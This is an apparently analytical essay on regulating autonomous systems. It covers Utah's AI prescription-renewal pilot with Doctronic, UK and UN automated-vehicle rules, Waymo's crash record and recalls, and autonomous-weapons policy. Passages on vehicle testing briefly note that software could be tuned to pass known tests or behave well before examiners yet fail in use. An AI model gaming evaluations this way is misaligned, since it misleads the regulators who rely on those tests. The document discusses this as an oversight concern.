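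The comparison with medical training has limits. An examiner who watches a junior doctor handle 50 cases can assume a good deal about the 51st, because people who can do difficult medicine can nearly always do the easy parts. An AI model's strengths and weaknesses are less predictable, and every copy of the model may make the same mistake, which could affect more patients than one badly trained doctor would. An AI system would therefore need more test cases than a trainee. It would also need new ones after each major change, because a developer can replace a model overnight.

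The AMA, the US Chamber of Commerce and others have objected that the boundaries between the paper's grades are unclear, that the regulatory burden jumps suddenly, and that the agency may lack legal authority.

The boundary between giving information and directing an action could be unclear. "Your blood pressure is above the recommended range" is information. Adding "so you may need a higher dose" arguably directs an action, and a chatbot could produce either sentence in reply to the same question. If the second sentence brought much heavier duties, a developer might make the chatbot vaguer to avoid them, even where patients would benefit from the advice. A developer could also add a token approval step to keep a product in the supervised grade. Requirements that rise gradually would weaken both incentives, but they would also make it harder for companies to know in advance what they have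 to do.

The legal objection depends on what the competency test is for. American law requires the FDA to seek reasonable assurance that a device is safe and effective, while the states license clinicians and regulate how they practise. The FDA could probably use a competency test as one kind of evidence about safety. Its legal position would be weaker if passing the test worked like a licence to practise medicine.

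The grid is not yet policy. Companies have no duty to follow it, and the FDA may change or abandon it.

### What Utah agreed with Doctronic

Utah has gone further than the FDA's paper by letting companies test autonomous prescribing on patients. Doctronic's executives would not say whether they had sought the FDA's permission, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Utah says its agreements relax only state rules and leave the FDA's powers unchanged.

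The agreement dates from October 2025, about three months before the launch. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out its terms. For 12 months, the state's licensing division will not enforce its rules on unlawful professional conduct, such as practising without a licence, against the software's renewals. Doctronic must follow its safety plan. Either the office or the company can end the agreement at any time and for any reason.

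The safety plan adds several checks to the database search. The patient photographs the pill bottle or an old label, and the software compares the name on it with the patient's verified identity. It then asks about the drug's effectiveness, side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent health changes and any blood tests that are due. It refers the case to a doctor if the answers conflict or fall outside its guidelines. Pharmacists can see that a renewal came from an AI system and send it to a Doctronic physician.

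The list of about 190 drugs excludes controlled substances, injectables and short courses of antibiotics. Patients must see a clinician after a limited number of renewals.

The pilot's three phases reduce the physician's role gradually:

| Phase | Renewals covered | Physician review |
|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 in each group of medicines | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| Two | Next 1,000 | Every renewal, after it has gone out |
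| Three | All later ones | A sample of 5–10% each month |

In phase two as described here, doctors would still review every renewal, but a patient might already have the medicine by then. This is stricter than the founders' account to Fierce Healthcare, which described a 10% sample.

The state also made phase one longer. The original threshold was 250 patients in total. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group of medicines must now reach 250 renewals separately, and moving to the next phase still requires the office's approval. This is a clear improvement because, under the old rule, most of the 250 patients could have been renewing blood pressure tablets, and the software would then have gained more freedom with blood thinners after handling almost none.

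Doctronic was still in phase one in August 2026 and can't have gone far beyond it by the end of September. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) reports state data that the Utah Investigative Journalism Project obtained. The data show that the company received 2,317 requests from January to September and that the AI completed fewer than 600. Even if patients had requested only the most popular drugs, 600 renewals could have brought at most two drug groups to 250.

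### The results so far

In May 2026 the state published results from the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and referred the other 28% to a physician. Physicians agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as laboratory results, in the other 9%. They judged 69% of the referrals appropriate and 31% overly cautious, TechTarget reported.

For every 1,000 cases, that means 720 recommended renewals, of which physicians accepted about 655 and asked for more information about 65. Of the 280 referrals, about 87 were unnecessary. The requests for more information, 9% of recommended renewals, are some evidence that the physicians read the cases, since doctors who approved everything unread would be unlikely to ask so often.

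Doctronic's physicians then sent the questioned renewals to a second physician. Fierce Healthcare reported that at least one physician thought the renewal appropriate in 97% of cases. This count is generous because the second physician looked only at renewals that the first had questioned, so a second opinion could raise the agreement rate but not lower it. If second physicians had also reviewed the 655 accepted renewals, they would probably have questioned some of those.

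A fairer comparison is how often doctors disagree with each other. The State of Utah reported in a presentation that the reviewers agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other. That suggests the AI's recommendations were within the normal range of medical opinion.

A deeper problem with all these percentages is that the physicians judged whether a renewal was appropriate based on the information the AI had gathered. Suppose a patient's kidneys have started to fail, but the patient doesn't know and the software has no access to the blood test. The software recommends a renewal, the physician sees nothing wrong, and the case counts as agreement. Researchers writing in JAMA Internal Medicine, whom Nonalgorithmic quotes, made this point about referrals: "Rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see."

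Doctronic has also advertised a much higher figure, telling Fortune (2026) that its system matches clinicians' decisions 99.2% of the time. In the company's proposal to the state, that figure is how often treatment plans matched in 500 urgent-care consultations. Deciding how to treat a new complaint is a different task from deciding whether a five-year-old prescription is still safe, so the figure is weak evidence of how well the system handles renewals.

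There is less evidence on harm. In the early months the state had heard of no serious incident, and Doctronic's own analysis rated the disagreements between software and physician as "minor-to-moderate risk" at worst. By September, both physicians had disagreed with the AI on 13 renewals that raised safety concerns. If the reviewed renewals were the 600 or so that the AI completed, that is a little over 2%. Ten volunteer clinicians are now reviewing the company's figures for the state.

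The state described the red-team findings only in general terms, as potential vulnerabilities "under adversarial usage". The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy concluded that the system's guardrails make harm to typical users unlikely, and that hard stops prevent it from dispensing controlled substances. Excluding addictive drugs removes the main reason to attack a renewal service. But a patient who has run out of medicine might give false answers to avoid a referral, without thinking of it as an attack.

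### The medical board's call to stop

In April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called for the immediate suspension of the pilot. It had learned of the agreement only after the system went live. The board argued that every refill requires a fresh clinical judgement about the dose, side effects, interactions and whether the drug still works, and that patients who renew without one may stay on outdated treatment for years. Its chair, Alan Smith, told KUER he feared that nothing would happen "until we have some deaths" (*Utah dismisses medical board call to halt its pioneering AI prescription program*, 2026).

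The state refused the next day. In its reply, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), the Utah Department of Commerce argued that the pilot already met the standard of care because a physician reviewed every renewal. Several medical professionals had examined the plan before launch, and the state had adopted many of their suggestions. The department also objected that 11 of the 14 board members had signed their recommendation outside a public meeting.

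The state had the better argument about immediate danger, because suspending phase one would have stopped a service in which doctors still approved everything. But the board was mainly concerned about renewals without a doctor, and in its reply the state defended those mostly by promising to check the results of phase one first. The board also had a fair complaint about procedure, since Doctronic's proposal had promised to share performance results with the board. The two sides have since set up a joint working group, which now comments on new proposals.

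### Who pays for a mistake

IDx-DR's maker accepted liability, but Doctronic tried to avoid it in its terms of service. In a memorandum of 6 May 2026, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) quoted a clause under which the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice". The terms also denied any doctor–patient relationship and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. Renewals cost $4 each, so the cap would usually be $200.

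The office proposed that Doctronic delete the malpractice clause entirely and, for renewals, stop denying a doctor–patient relationship and stop applying the cap. It reasoned that Doctronic was in effect exercising clinical judgement, which exposes any doctor to malpractice claims. The proposal was not an order, but the office could have ended the pilot if Doctronic had refused.

A later state presentation listed updated terms among the pilot's improvements, and the office now says that its contracts forbid companies from broadly disclaiming liability for medical harm. But the JAMA Internal Medicine article, published on 31 August, reported terms that denied the relationship, capped damages and required individual arbitration. The article may describe an older version. Doctronic carries malpractice insurance that covers the AI, and the agreement preserves patients' right to sue. A patient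 with a good claim should therefore have someone to sue, although arbitration and a cap on damages could make a claim hardly worth pursuing.

Professional discipline is weaker than civil liability here. In its answers to the public, the state stresses that every prescription carries the name of a licensed physician and that licensing standards for these professionals are "untouched". But under the agreement, the licensing division will not enforce several conduct rules against a physician who relies on the AI, serves only as the named prescriber and has no direct contact with the patient. This protects the physician from blame for decisions the software made, but it also means the name on the label provides less accountability than patients might assume.

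### Does widening autonomy in steps work?

The argument for staged release is that nobody can know beforehand how well a system will perform, and small supervised trials are a way to find out with little risk. Utah's pilot supports this. Within the pilot's first year, the state extended phase one and removed two drugs, flecainide and butalbital. It also proposed stricter rules for others. For blood thinners, the software would ask about bruising, bleeding and planned surgery, and refer the patient to a doctor after any "yes". The patient would also have to see a doctor after about 90 days and have current laboratory results on file.

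But 250 renewals are too few to establish that a system is safe. By the rule of three, if 250 renewals passed without a serious mistake, the true rate could still be as high as 1.2%, or about one in 83. Even after 1,250, it could be about one in 400. The first two phases can reveal frequent mistakes but not a danger that appears once in 10,000 renewals, so rare harm has to be detected in phase three, after most of the supervision has ended.

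In phase one, physicians can also stop bad renewals before they reach patients, so the absence of injuries reflects the software and the doctors together. How often the doctors disagree with the software is a more useful measure, but its implications for safety depend on whether following the software in those cases would have hurt anyone.

Adam Oskowitz, one of Doctronic's founders, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals, since physicians found many referrals overly cautious. That may be sensible, but the 91% agreement rate was measured on the cautious version. A version that approves more borderline cases should go through phase one again, at least for the drugs affected.

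Staged release is also slow. At fewer than 600 completed renewals in nine months, nine medicine groups would need almost three years to reach 250 each, even if demand were spread evenly. The state can extend a pilot to three years at most. Doctronic will therefore have strong reasons to ask for a lower threshold, and the state should judge any such request on the evidence about harm.

A promise to widen autonomy "as evidence builds" means little without a defined threshold. The published agreement lists what Doctronic must measure, including how often its AI agrees with physicians, but sets no minimum score. Utah set one in a newer pilot, which in October 2026 let Nolla Health's AI issue first prescriptions, for mild to moderate acne. At first, two physicians must approve each prescription. Review can move to after the prescription is issued only once the physicians have agreed with the AI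 at least 95% of the time over hundreds of cases and the software has never missed an absolute exclusion, such as pregnancy. The state also has to specify how to calculate agreement, because Doctronic would fail a 95% test on its first reviewers' 91% but pass on the 97% figure.

Nolla's pilot has other safeguards. The AI may prescribe only topical treatments, and it must turn away minors and people with severe acne. If a severe adverse event occurs, the service immediately returns to full physician review. This rule is important because staged release is safe only if the AI's autonomy can be reduced as quickly as it was increased.

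*Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) reports that Utah has admitted two more renewal services and an AI physiotherapy service, and that two large health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, have joined the effort. Michelle Mello of Stanford warned of "scope creep", in which a company changes an accepted tool with less scrutiny than the tool first faced. Separate agreements for each company and task are a reasonable defence against this.

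### Actual care or ideal care?

The medical board compared Doctronic with a doctor who reassesses the patient at every renewal, while the state, in its May memorandum, compared it with usual practice. Covering doctors often approve renewals from a queue with little individual review. Telehealth companies renew drugs for patients whose earlier records they can't see. A Utah pharmacist may give an emergency refill, normally 30 days' supply, using only the pharmacy's own records. Requiring Doctronic to obtain a full medical record would therefore hold it to a standard that several existing services don't meet.

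The state is right not to compare the chatbot with perfect care. About 22% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider, according to figures the memorandum cites, and some of them would get no medicine without the chatbot. European medical device law also weighs benefits against risks, and it would be odd to leave out the benefit to patients who would otherwise go untreated.

However, the memorandum offers little evidence about how good ordinary renewals are, and the office concedes that precise national data on how carefully doctors review them are limited. Some of the memorandum's comparisons are also weak, as the office acknowledges. For example, an emergency refill covers a short gap, and the pharmacist may know the customer, whereas Doctronic's patients have chronic conditions, for which old test results and slow changes matter most.

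Whether the software makes renewals safer can depend on which doctor it is compared with. Suppose it makes 20 unsafe renewals per 1,000, a hurried doctor makes 30 and a careful doctor makes 5. The software would make renewals safer for the hurried doctor's patients and less safe for the careful doctor's. Its overall effect depends on who uses it, which the state admits it doesn't know.

The office considered three policies on medical records. The first would require Doctronic to obtain a patient's record or hold a free video appointment before renewing any prescription. The second would require it to offer both and note why a patient declined. The third would change nothing. The office recommended the second, mainly because the drug list already left out the medicines for which records matter most. Yet the list included certain blood thinners and the diuretic chlorthalidone. In the same memorandum,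 the office asked for laboratory results before the software renews the blood thinners, and for a blood test with chlorthalidone.

A better policy would vary with the drug. Records could be optional for hay fever tablets and compulsory for medicines that need regular blood tests. The office's specific proposals were already moving in this direction. The care patients actually receive is a good minimum standard for admitting a system, but it doesn't justify leaving out a blood test that would prevent serious harm.

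Utah could also measure the quality of ordinary care instead of assuming it. Reviewers could judge a mixture of renewals by Doctronic and local doctors against the patients' full records, without knowing which were which. This would show whether the software makes more unsafe decisions than the people it replaces. It would not measure what patients lose when they skip an appointment. Smith told Perrone that patients' health has often changed when he sees them after six months. To measure that loss, the state would have to follow both groups of patients for a year or more and count missed medicines, injuries and late diagnoses.

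## Driverless road vehicles

Utah let software renew prescriptions by agreeing not to enforce some of its own rules for a year. Road law, by contrast, is moving towards a permanent procedure for approving driverless cars. To write one, lawmakers have had to define driving without a driver, decide how safe it must be, and choose who is responsible for the car's mistakes.

### The British test

Under the UK's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, a vehicle travels autonomously if its equipment, rather than an individual, controls it and no individual is monitoring the vehicle or its surroundings "with a view to immediate intervention" in the driving.

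The second condition excludes a car that steers and brakes by itself while the person at the wheel watches the road. It would also exclude a car that someone watches remotely on video, ready to brake. Waymo's taxis would probably qualify. Their software can contact remote staff for help interpreting an unusual scene, but those staff don't watch each trip in order to take over.

To be authorised, a vehicle must also be able to travel autonomously "safely and legally". Under the Act, a vehicle travels safely if it does so to an acceptably safe standard, and legally if its risk of committing a traffic infraction is acceptably low. The Act therefore permits some residual risk. The transport secretary judges both requirements for particular places and circumstances, so a car could pass for motorways in daylight and fail for city streets at night. The authorisation must list these places and circumstances,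 which makes the operational domain part of the legal permission.

### Who answers for the driving

Every authorised vehicle must have an "authorised self-driving entity", presumably usually the carmaker or the software developer. The entity has general responsibility for ensuring that the vehicle continues to pass the test, and must be competent, of good repute and financially sound. The transport secretary can suspend or withdraw an authorisation without the entity's agreement if the vehicle no longer passes or has committed even one traffic infraction.

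Some authorised features will need a "user-in-charge", a person who sits where they could take control but isn't driving. While the feature is engaged, the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* protects this person, with some exceptions, from prosecution for offences that arise from the way the vehicle is driven. If the car runs a red light while the user reads a book, the user commits no offence. The protection doesn't cover matters unrelated to the driving, such as a lack of insurance.

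The car may prompt the user to take over. It must then give them enough time to prepare, keep driving safely in the meantime, and deal safely with the situation if they don't respond. This largely avoids a moral crumple zone, because the law doesn't require someone to prevent a mistake when it allows them not to watch the road.

Other features will work with no user-in-charge, as in an empty taxi. The Act allows the government to license operators for these journeys. The operators would be responsible for detecting and responding to problems during the journey.

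No car can get this authorisation yet. The transport secretary cannot authorise any vehicle until Parliament approves a statement of safety principles, and the government published only a draft in June 2026. It expects the full framework by late 2027, according to Beyond the Vote's *Letter from the Minister for Roads and Buses, Department for Transport* (2026). Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime* explains that the first important parts of the Act to take effect concern automated taxi and bus services.

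### The careful and competent driver

The safety principles must aim for automated vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and for their use to make British roads safer. The Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026), the consultation on the draft principles, explains that the careful and competent driver is a higher standard than the average driver, because the average includes people who are drunk, distracted or careless.

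Some respondents to an earlier call for evidence thought the standard of a competent and careful driver was too low for machines that never get tired. The department proposes to keep it, partly because nobody has defined a higher one that developers could measure themselves against. The UN's rules use the same standard, and the department expects that extra British requirements would delay the cars and their safety benefits.

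The department also rejected a numerical target, such as a fixed percentage fewer collisions than human drivers. Small British trials couldn't produce enough data to show that a car had met one, and collision figures are available only after the cars are on the road. The draft instead lists ten principles, most of which describe good driving. For example, a car should obey temporary restrictions, such as those at roadworks, and respond safely to instructions from the emergency services. It should also avoid "any disproportionate increase in risk to any group", which would give pedestrians some protection if a fleet made its passengers safer by increasing the risk to people on foot.

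Examiners can observe a car's behaviour before it goes on sale, which is a great advantage. The department reasons that if each vehicle behaves like a careful and competent driver, the vehicles together will be as safe as such drivers. This may not follow, because a car could drive perfectly for its examiners and still make a rare mistake that no careful person would make. The Act partly addresses this risk by requiring the transport secretary to assess the fleet's actual performance every year.

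### The UN rules

On 24 June 2026 a UN forum on vehicle regulations adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving. The forum voted twice on the same requirements because they fall under two treaties, CTV News reported. UN Regulation No. 185 comes under a 1958 agreement whose members accept one another's vehicle approvals. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 comes under a 1998 agreement that includes the United States, Canada and China and does not provide for mutual recognition.

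Regulation 185 is not yet in force. A treaty notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives the members of the 1958 agreement six months to object. The regulation will take effect around the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them object.

The rules impose five main duties on manufacturers:

1. **Safety management system.** The company needs procedures for safety from development until after the vehicle is in use, and both internal and independent auditors check them.
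2. **Credible testing.** The company tests in simulation, on tracks and on real roads. It must also show that the simulator is realistic. If the real car needs 40 metres to stop on a wet road, the simulated one shouldn't stop in 30.
3. **Safety case.** The company sets out claims, arguments and evidence that the system is free from "unreasonable risk" in its operational domain.
4. **In-service monitoring.** The company investigates safety problems on the road and reports them to the authorities.
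5. **Data recording.** The vehicle stores safety-related data so that investigators can reconstruct what the system did.

The rules include requirements for the driving itself, such as that it "shall not cause a collision". But they set no numerical thresholds, according to *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, an analysis of the draft by the law firm Sidley. One of the drafting group's leaders told the forum that the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass-or-fail tests, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026).

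Pass-or-fail tests suit automated driving less well than they suit brakes. A car that stops within a set distance on a test track will do much the same on a similar road, but a car that avoids a dummy pedestrian on a track may still fail to detect a child who steps out from behind a van. A developer who knows the tests in advance can also tune the software to pass them. Measuring the rate of deaths on real roads would take hundreds of millions of miles of driving. The EU reached a similar conclusion in its 2022 rules, which supplemented tests with the manufacturer's own safety documentation because of the "complexity of automated driving systems" (EUR-Lex).

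The weakness of a safety case is that the manufacturer chooses the arguments and produces most of the evidence. Two authorities could also reach different verdicts on the same case. Under the 1958 agreement, a manufacturer could then apply to the most lenient authority and sell the car in the other member countries. A guidance document should reduce such differences, but the forum won't vote on it before March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026).

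### When is a risk unreasonable?

The guidance has to help authorities decide when a fault found on the road poses an unreasonable risk. In May 2026 SAE, the engineers' association that defined the levels of driving automation, proposed that a performance problem should count as such a risk only if its frequency and severity make it unreasonable within the declared operational domain. The factors listed in the guidance would be examples to consider, not automatic proof of unreasonable risk, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026).

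There is a good argument against treating every error by a driverless vehicle as an unreasonable risk. Every driver sometimes brakes late or misreads a sign. If each such error counted, no system could stay on the road, and authorities might overlook serious faults among thousands of trivial ones.

The frequency of a new fault is hard to estimate, and the manufacturer holds most of the data. It is also unclear whether severity should mean the harm that happened or the harm that could have happened. Suppose three cars out of thousands drive into a closed lane where people are repairing the road, and nobody is hurt. The fault has been rare and harmless so far, but the next car could kill a worker. Potential harm seems the better measure, since the purpose of monitoring is to act before someone dies. Manufacturers should also have to report such events whether or not they consider the risk unreasonable,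 so that the authority can judge for itself.

That judgement may become harder because some developers now use a single AI model for the whole driving task, from interpreting camera images to choosing what to do. Japan has warned the UN's experts that it can be difficult to reproduce such a system's behaviour or find the root cause of an accident, according to GlobalAutoRegs. If nobody knows why a car entered the closed lane, it is hard to estimate how often that will happen again.

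### Type approval and self-certification

EU countries use type approval, in which an authority tests and approves a vehicle before the manufacturer may sell it. In the United States, manufacturers themselves certify that their vehicles meet the federal safety standards. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) writes those standards, and it can investigate defects and take corrective action afterwards. American law requires the standards to be specific and objective, which is easier to achieve for a part such as a seat belt than for a safety case, the manufacturer's structured argument that a vehicle is safe.

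The United States voted for the global rules, but the vote doesn't change American law. Sidley wrote in March 2026 that there was no federal regulation for automated driving systems and that the country would almost certainly not copy the UN text into its own law. The SELF DRIVE Act, a bill introduced in February, would expand NHTSA's authority and replace the varying state rules with a clearer federal framework. NHTSA is updating its voluntary guidance and will accept comments until at least July 2027.

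Once automated vehicles are in use, the federal regulator NHTSA requires the companies that operate them to report crashes, including many minor ones. The states decide who may run a driverless service. California, for instance, issues separate permits for testing with a driver, testing without one, and carrying the public. It can also take permits away, as it did with Waymo's former rival Cruise.

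The American system has let companies put driverless taxis on the road years before a European-style authority would probably have approved them. The public therefore bore the risk before anyone knew how large it was, but this early use has also produced far more evidence about how safe these cars are.

### The record of driverless taxis

Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo compares the number of crashes they had with the number expected of human drivers over the same distance in the same areas. The totals in the first three rows below are calculated from its published percentages.

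| Type of crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | −95% |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | −82% |
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | −82% |
| Injury, pedestrian involved | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Injury, vehicles colliding at an intersection | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| Injury, one vehicle hitting another from behind | 169 | 88 | −48% |

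The figures include every crash, regardless of fault. This may explain why the reduction is smallest for collisions from behind, since careful driving does little to protect a car from an inattentive driver following it.

Waymo calculates the human figures from police records and mileage estimates for the same counties. It leaves out motorways, then gives more weight to the districts where its taxis drive most. It also allows for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that people never report to the police. This last adjustment raises the human crash rate, but without it Waymo would still have about 74% fewer injury crashes than human drivers.

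Another objection is that Waymo's cars are newer than most, and new cars have better safety equipment. A study with the insurer Swiss Re addressed this by comparing Waymo's insurance claims over 25 million miles with those for recent models driven by people. Waymo had 86% fewer claims for property damage and 90% fewer for injuries.

The comparison has other limits. It doesn't adjust for the time of day, and the cities have little snow. It pools results from different software versions, so it can't show whether the latest one is better or worse. Waymo does the analysis itself, though it publishes the data, and scientific journals have reviewed the method. The comparison also uses all human drivers, including drunk ones, so it doesn't establish that the cars meet Britain's higher standard.

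The record is long enough to draw conclusions about injuries and airbag crashes overall, and also about serious injuries, even though there were only three serious-injury crashes. Allowing for chance, the long-run number of these crashes over this distance could plausibly be as high as nine, which would still be about 85% below the human figure of 58.

Waymo's driving record is too short to support some narrower claims. Waymo's page lists a 100% reduction in serious injuries in Atlanta, but human drivers would have had only about two crashes with serious injuries over the 8.6 million miles driven there. A fleet no safer than human drivers would have none about 15% of the time. Waymo also had nine head-on crashes in which an airbag opened, against an expected 13, which is not a statistically significant reduction.

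Waymo accepts that it hasn't driven far enough to draw a conclusion from deaths alone. Its total is close to the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated would be enough, but their figure applies only to a fleet with no deaths.

### A failure that averages hide

In June 2026 Waymo recalled more than 3,800 taxis because they might enter closed motorway construction zones at speed (Dent, 2026, *Waymo recalls over 3,800 robotaxis that might drive onto closed freeways*). Some had driven past signs saying the ramp was closed (CBS News, *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*). In this kind of recall, the company corrects the software and the cars can stay in service.

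The problem came back on 5 November, when three Waymo taxis entered an active construction closure on Highway 101 south of San Francisco. In another incident, on Interstate 280, a Waymo tried to pass police cars that were deliberately slowing the traffic. California barred Waymo from the state's motorways from 11 November, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety", according to *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026). Waymo replied that the Highway 101 incidents had involved no injuries or collisions.

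Waymo then stopped using motorways in every city, although the order covered only California. This was the second time that year that safety problems had halted its motorway rides in the state, according to Potter in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. Later in November the company issued two recalls covering all 4,488 of its vehicles, one for entering closed lanes and one for failing to stay stopped when police signalled by hand, Rivers (2026) reported in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*.

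None of this appears in Waymo's crash comparison, which covers only ordinary streets. Even if it included motorways, it would not record a car driving through a work site as a failure unless the car hit someone. An earlier recall, in December 2025, concerned taxis that drove past stopped school buses, which would also not show up in injury figures unless a taxi hit a child.

Such faults deserve more concern than an equal number of human mistakes because the cars share their software. If one human driver misreads a row of cones, the next will probably read it correctly, but here three taxis made the same mistake at the same closure. Shared software also allows a correction to reach the whole fleet quickly, though the events of November show that the first correction may not work.

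The British principles would have helped, since they cover both roadworks and police instructions. A careful and competent driver doesn't enter a closed lane, however good their accident record. Regulators therefore need both crash rates, which can establish that a fleet is safer than the drivers it replaces, and tests of specific behaviour, which can reveal a dangerous habit before it kills anyone. California's response seems proportionate, because it removed motorways from the operational domain and left the taxis on the streets where their record is good.

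### Supervised and driverless cars

A driver watching over an automated car can make it safer. An attentive driver would have seen the cones on Highway 101 and steered away. Drivers can also use their judgement in situations that the system's developers never thought of. The system can help the driver too, since keeping a tired driver in lane may prevent a crash.

Drivers, like other overseers, tend to lose attention when failures are rare. This can happen even to people who, unlike ordinary owners, are paid to watch the road. In March 2018 a test car operated by Uber killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while the employee who was supposed to be watching the road was looking at a phone.

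Drivers also have much less time to react than someone reviewing an invoice. A car at 65 miles an hour travels about 29 metres a second. If its driver needs five seconds to look up, understand the problem and take control, the car will have gone 145 metres before they do.

A driverless car can't rely on a driver to take over, so its developer has to build a system that copes with its own failures, usually by stopping somewhere safe. The developer of a supervised system can leave that to the driver. The supervised car may therefore be less safe when something goes wrong, even if its software is equally good at normal driving.

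Direct evidence on whether driverless cars are safer than supervised systems is limited. In 2024 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American insurers fund, reported little evidence that partial automation prevents crashes, though this doesn't show that it causes them. Waymo's figures are much better, but they come from one company that runs professionally maintained cars on carefully mapped city streets. Owners often use supervised systems on motorways, where there are fewer crashes per mile, so comparing the two crash rates would be misleading.

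Cars that let the driver look away but may require them to take over have some of the problems of both driver assistance and full automation. In autumn 2026, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the road safety organisation ETSC proposed changes to the UN rules for this handover. The car would have to stop showing a film, for instance, as soon as the handover began. It would give up control gradually and could take it back if the driver wasn't driving safely. Drivers would have to be in a position to drive instead of having to touch the steering wheel, since someone can hold the wheel while staring at a phone. They could look at any of several places that matter for driving, rather than a single one, but would have to respond appropriately to the handover.

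The new UN rules don't apply to cars that a driver has to supervise, which come under a separate regulation on driver assistance. Under the British Act, such cars don't count as autonomous, so the driver has no immunity and the car needs no authorised self-driving entity. This makes sense if the driver is in control, but it gives a manufacturer a reason to call a system supervised even when it expects that many owners won't watch the road. Regulators could reduce that incentive by requiring manufacturers to measure how quickly ordinary owners respond to failures after months of use, and to restrict the system if those owners respond too slowly.

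## Autonomous weapons and automated trading

Road regulators argue about how safe a driverless car must be, but few would forbid one that was safe enough. Governments disagree more deeply about autonomous weapons. Some want to prohibit any machine that chooses people as targets, while others see no need for new rules. Financial regulators have long let programs trade without a person approving each order, as long as a firm limits what the programs can do and takes responsibility for the results.

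### The American directive

The US Department of Defense first issued Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomous weapons, in 2012. The 2023 version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". Engaging a target means using force against it. A weapon counts as autonomous even if an operator watches it and can override it. A semi-autonomous weapon is meant to engage only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected.

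The directive requires autonomous weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't ban these weapons or require a person to approve each strike. Three senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before formal development and again before they enter service, though the deputy secretary of defense can waive this requirement when the military need is urgent. A weapon that can't finish an attack within the time and area its commander intended must stop or prompt its operator for more input.

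The directive explicitly allows residual risk. Designers must reduce unintended attacks "to acceptable levels" while still achieving the mission, and the directive distinguishes this from minimising risk by never attacking anything. It gives no figure for an acceptable level.

The best defence of the word "appropriate" is that the time available for a decision varies. A crew under missile attack has seconds, whereas a commander planning an air strike may have days, so a fixed rule would suit one of them badly. But the word sets no minimum, and Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the Pentagon for keeping this ambiguity when it revised the directive. The wording had become central to the American position at the United Nations, as the think tank CNAS (2023) pointed out, so changing it would have had diplomatic consequences.

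The directive's wording may now become law. On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that days later a Senate committee finished a draft defence bill that would require "appropriate levels of human judgment" by statute. The Pentagon would then need Congress to change the requirement, whereas it can rewrite the directive itself.

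### Meaningful human control

Many states and campaign groups prefer the phrase "meaningful human control". The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) usually writes "human judgement and control" but has much the same concern. The ICRC (2026) explains that an autonomous weapon strikes when its surroundings match a general target profile, so its user can't know in advance exactly who or what it will hit. On this view, the user must not only decide to launch the weapon but also be able to anticipate and limit what it does afterwards.

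A UN draft from summer 2026 turned this into specific measures, which Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026) lists:

1. A responsible chain of command lets a human assess whether the attack is legal.
2. Commanders limit the scale of the operation, the types of target, the time, the area and the number of attacks.
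3. Only a human can change the weapon's targets and mission.
4. Someone can deactivate or neutralise it.

None of these measures requires a person to approve each strike. The American directive and the UN draft both allow a weapon to fire by itself, and the draft mainly adds detail about what a person must do beforehand.

The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes banning autonomous weapons that target people, because the ICRC doubts that they could reliably spare the wounded or those who are surrendering. It also proposes restricting other autonomous weapons to attacking objects that are military by nature, such as tanks. A bus is a legitimate target only while it carries troops, so a weapon that attacks it an hour later may kill civilian passengers.

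### A landmine, a ship's gun and a drone

A landmine kills without an operator, sometimes years after someone laid it. The American directive excludes mines. The campaign group Article 36 argued in *A36 comments on 26 July rolling text* (2024) that mines fit the UN's description of an autonomous weapon, although the draft at the time excluded them too. A mine fails nearly every test of meaningful control, since nobody knows who will step on it and most mines can't be switched off. A mine that disarms itself after two days in a fenced field is under more control, but it still can't recognise a soldier who is trying to surrender.

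The ICRC's proposed ban covers weapons set off by a person's "presence, proximity or contact", the same wording as the 1997 treaty against anti-personnel mines. That treaty shows that states can ban a weapon because people lack control over it, but also that such a ban is fragile. Several European countries have recently withdrawn from the treaty over threats from Russia, according to ThePrint.

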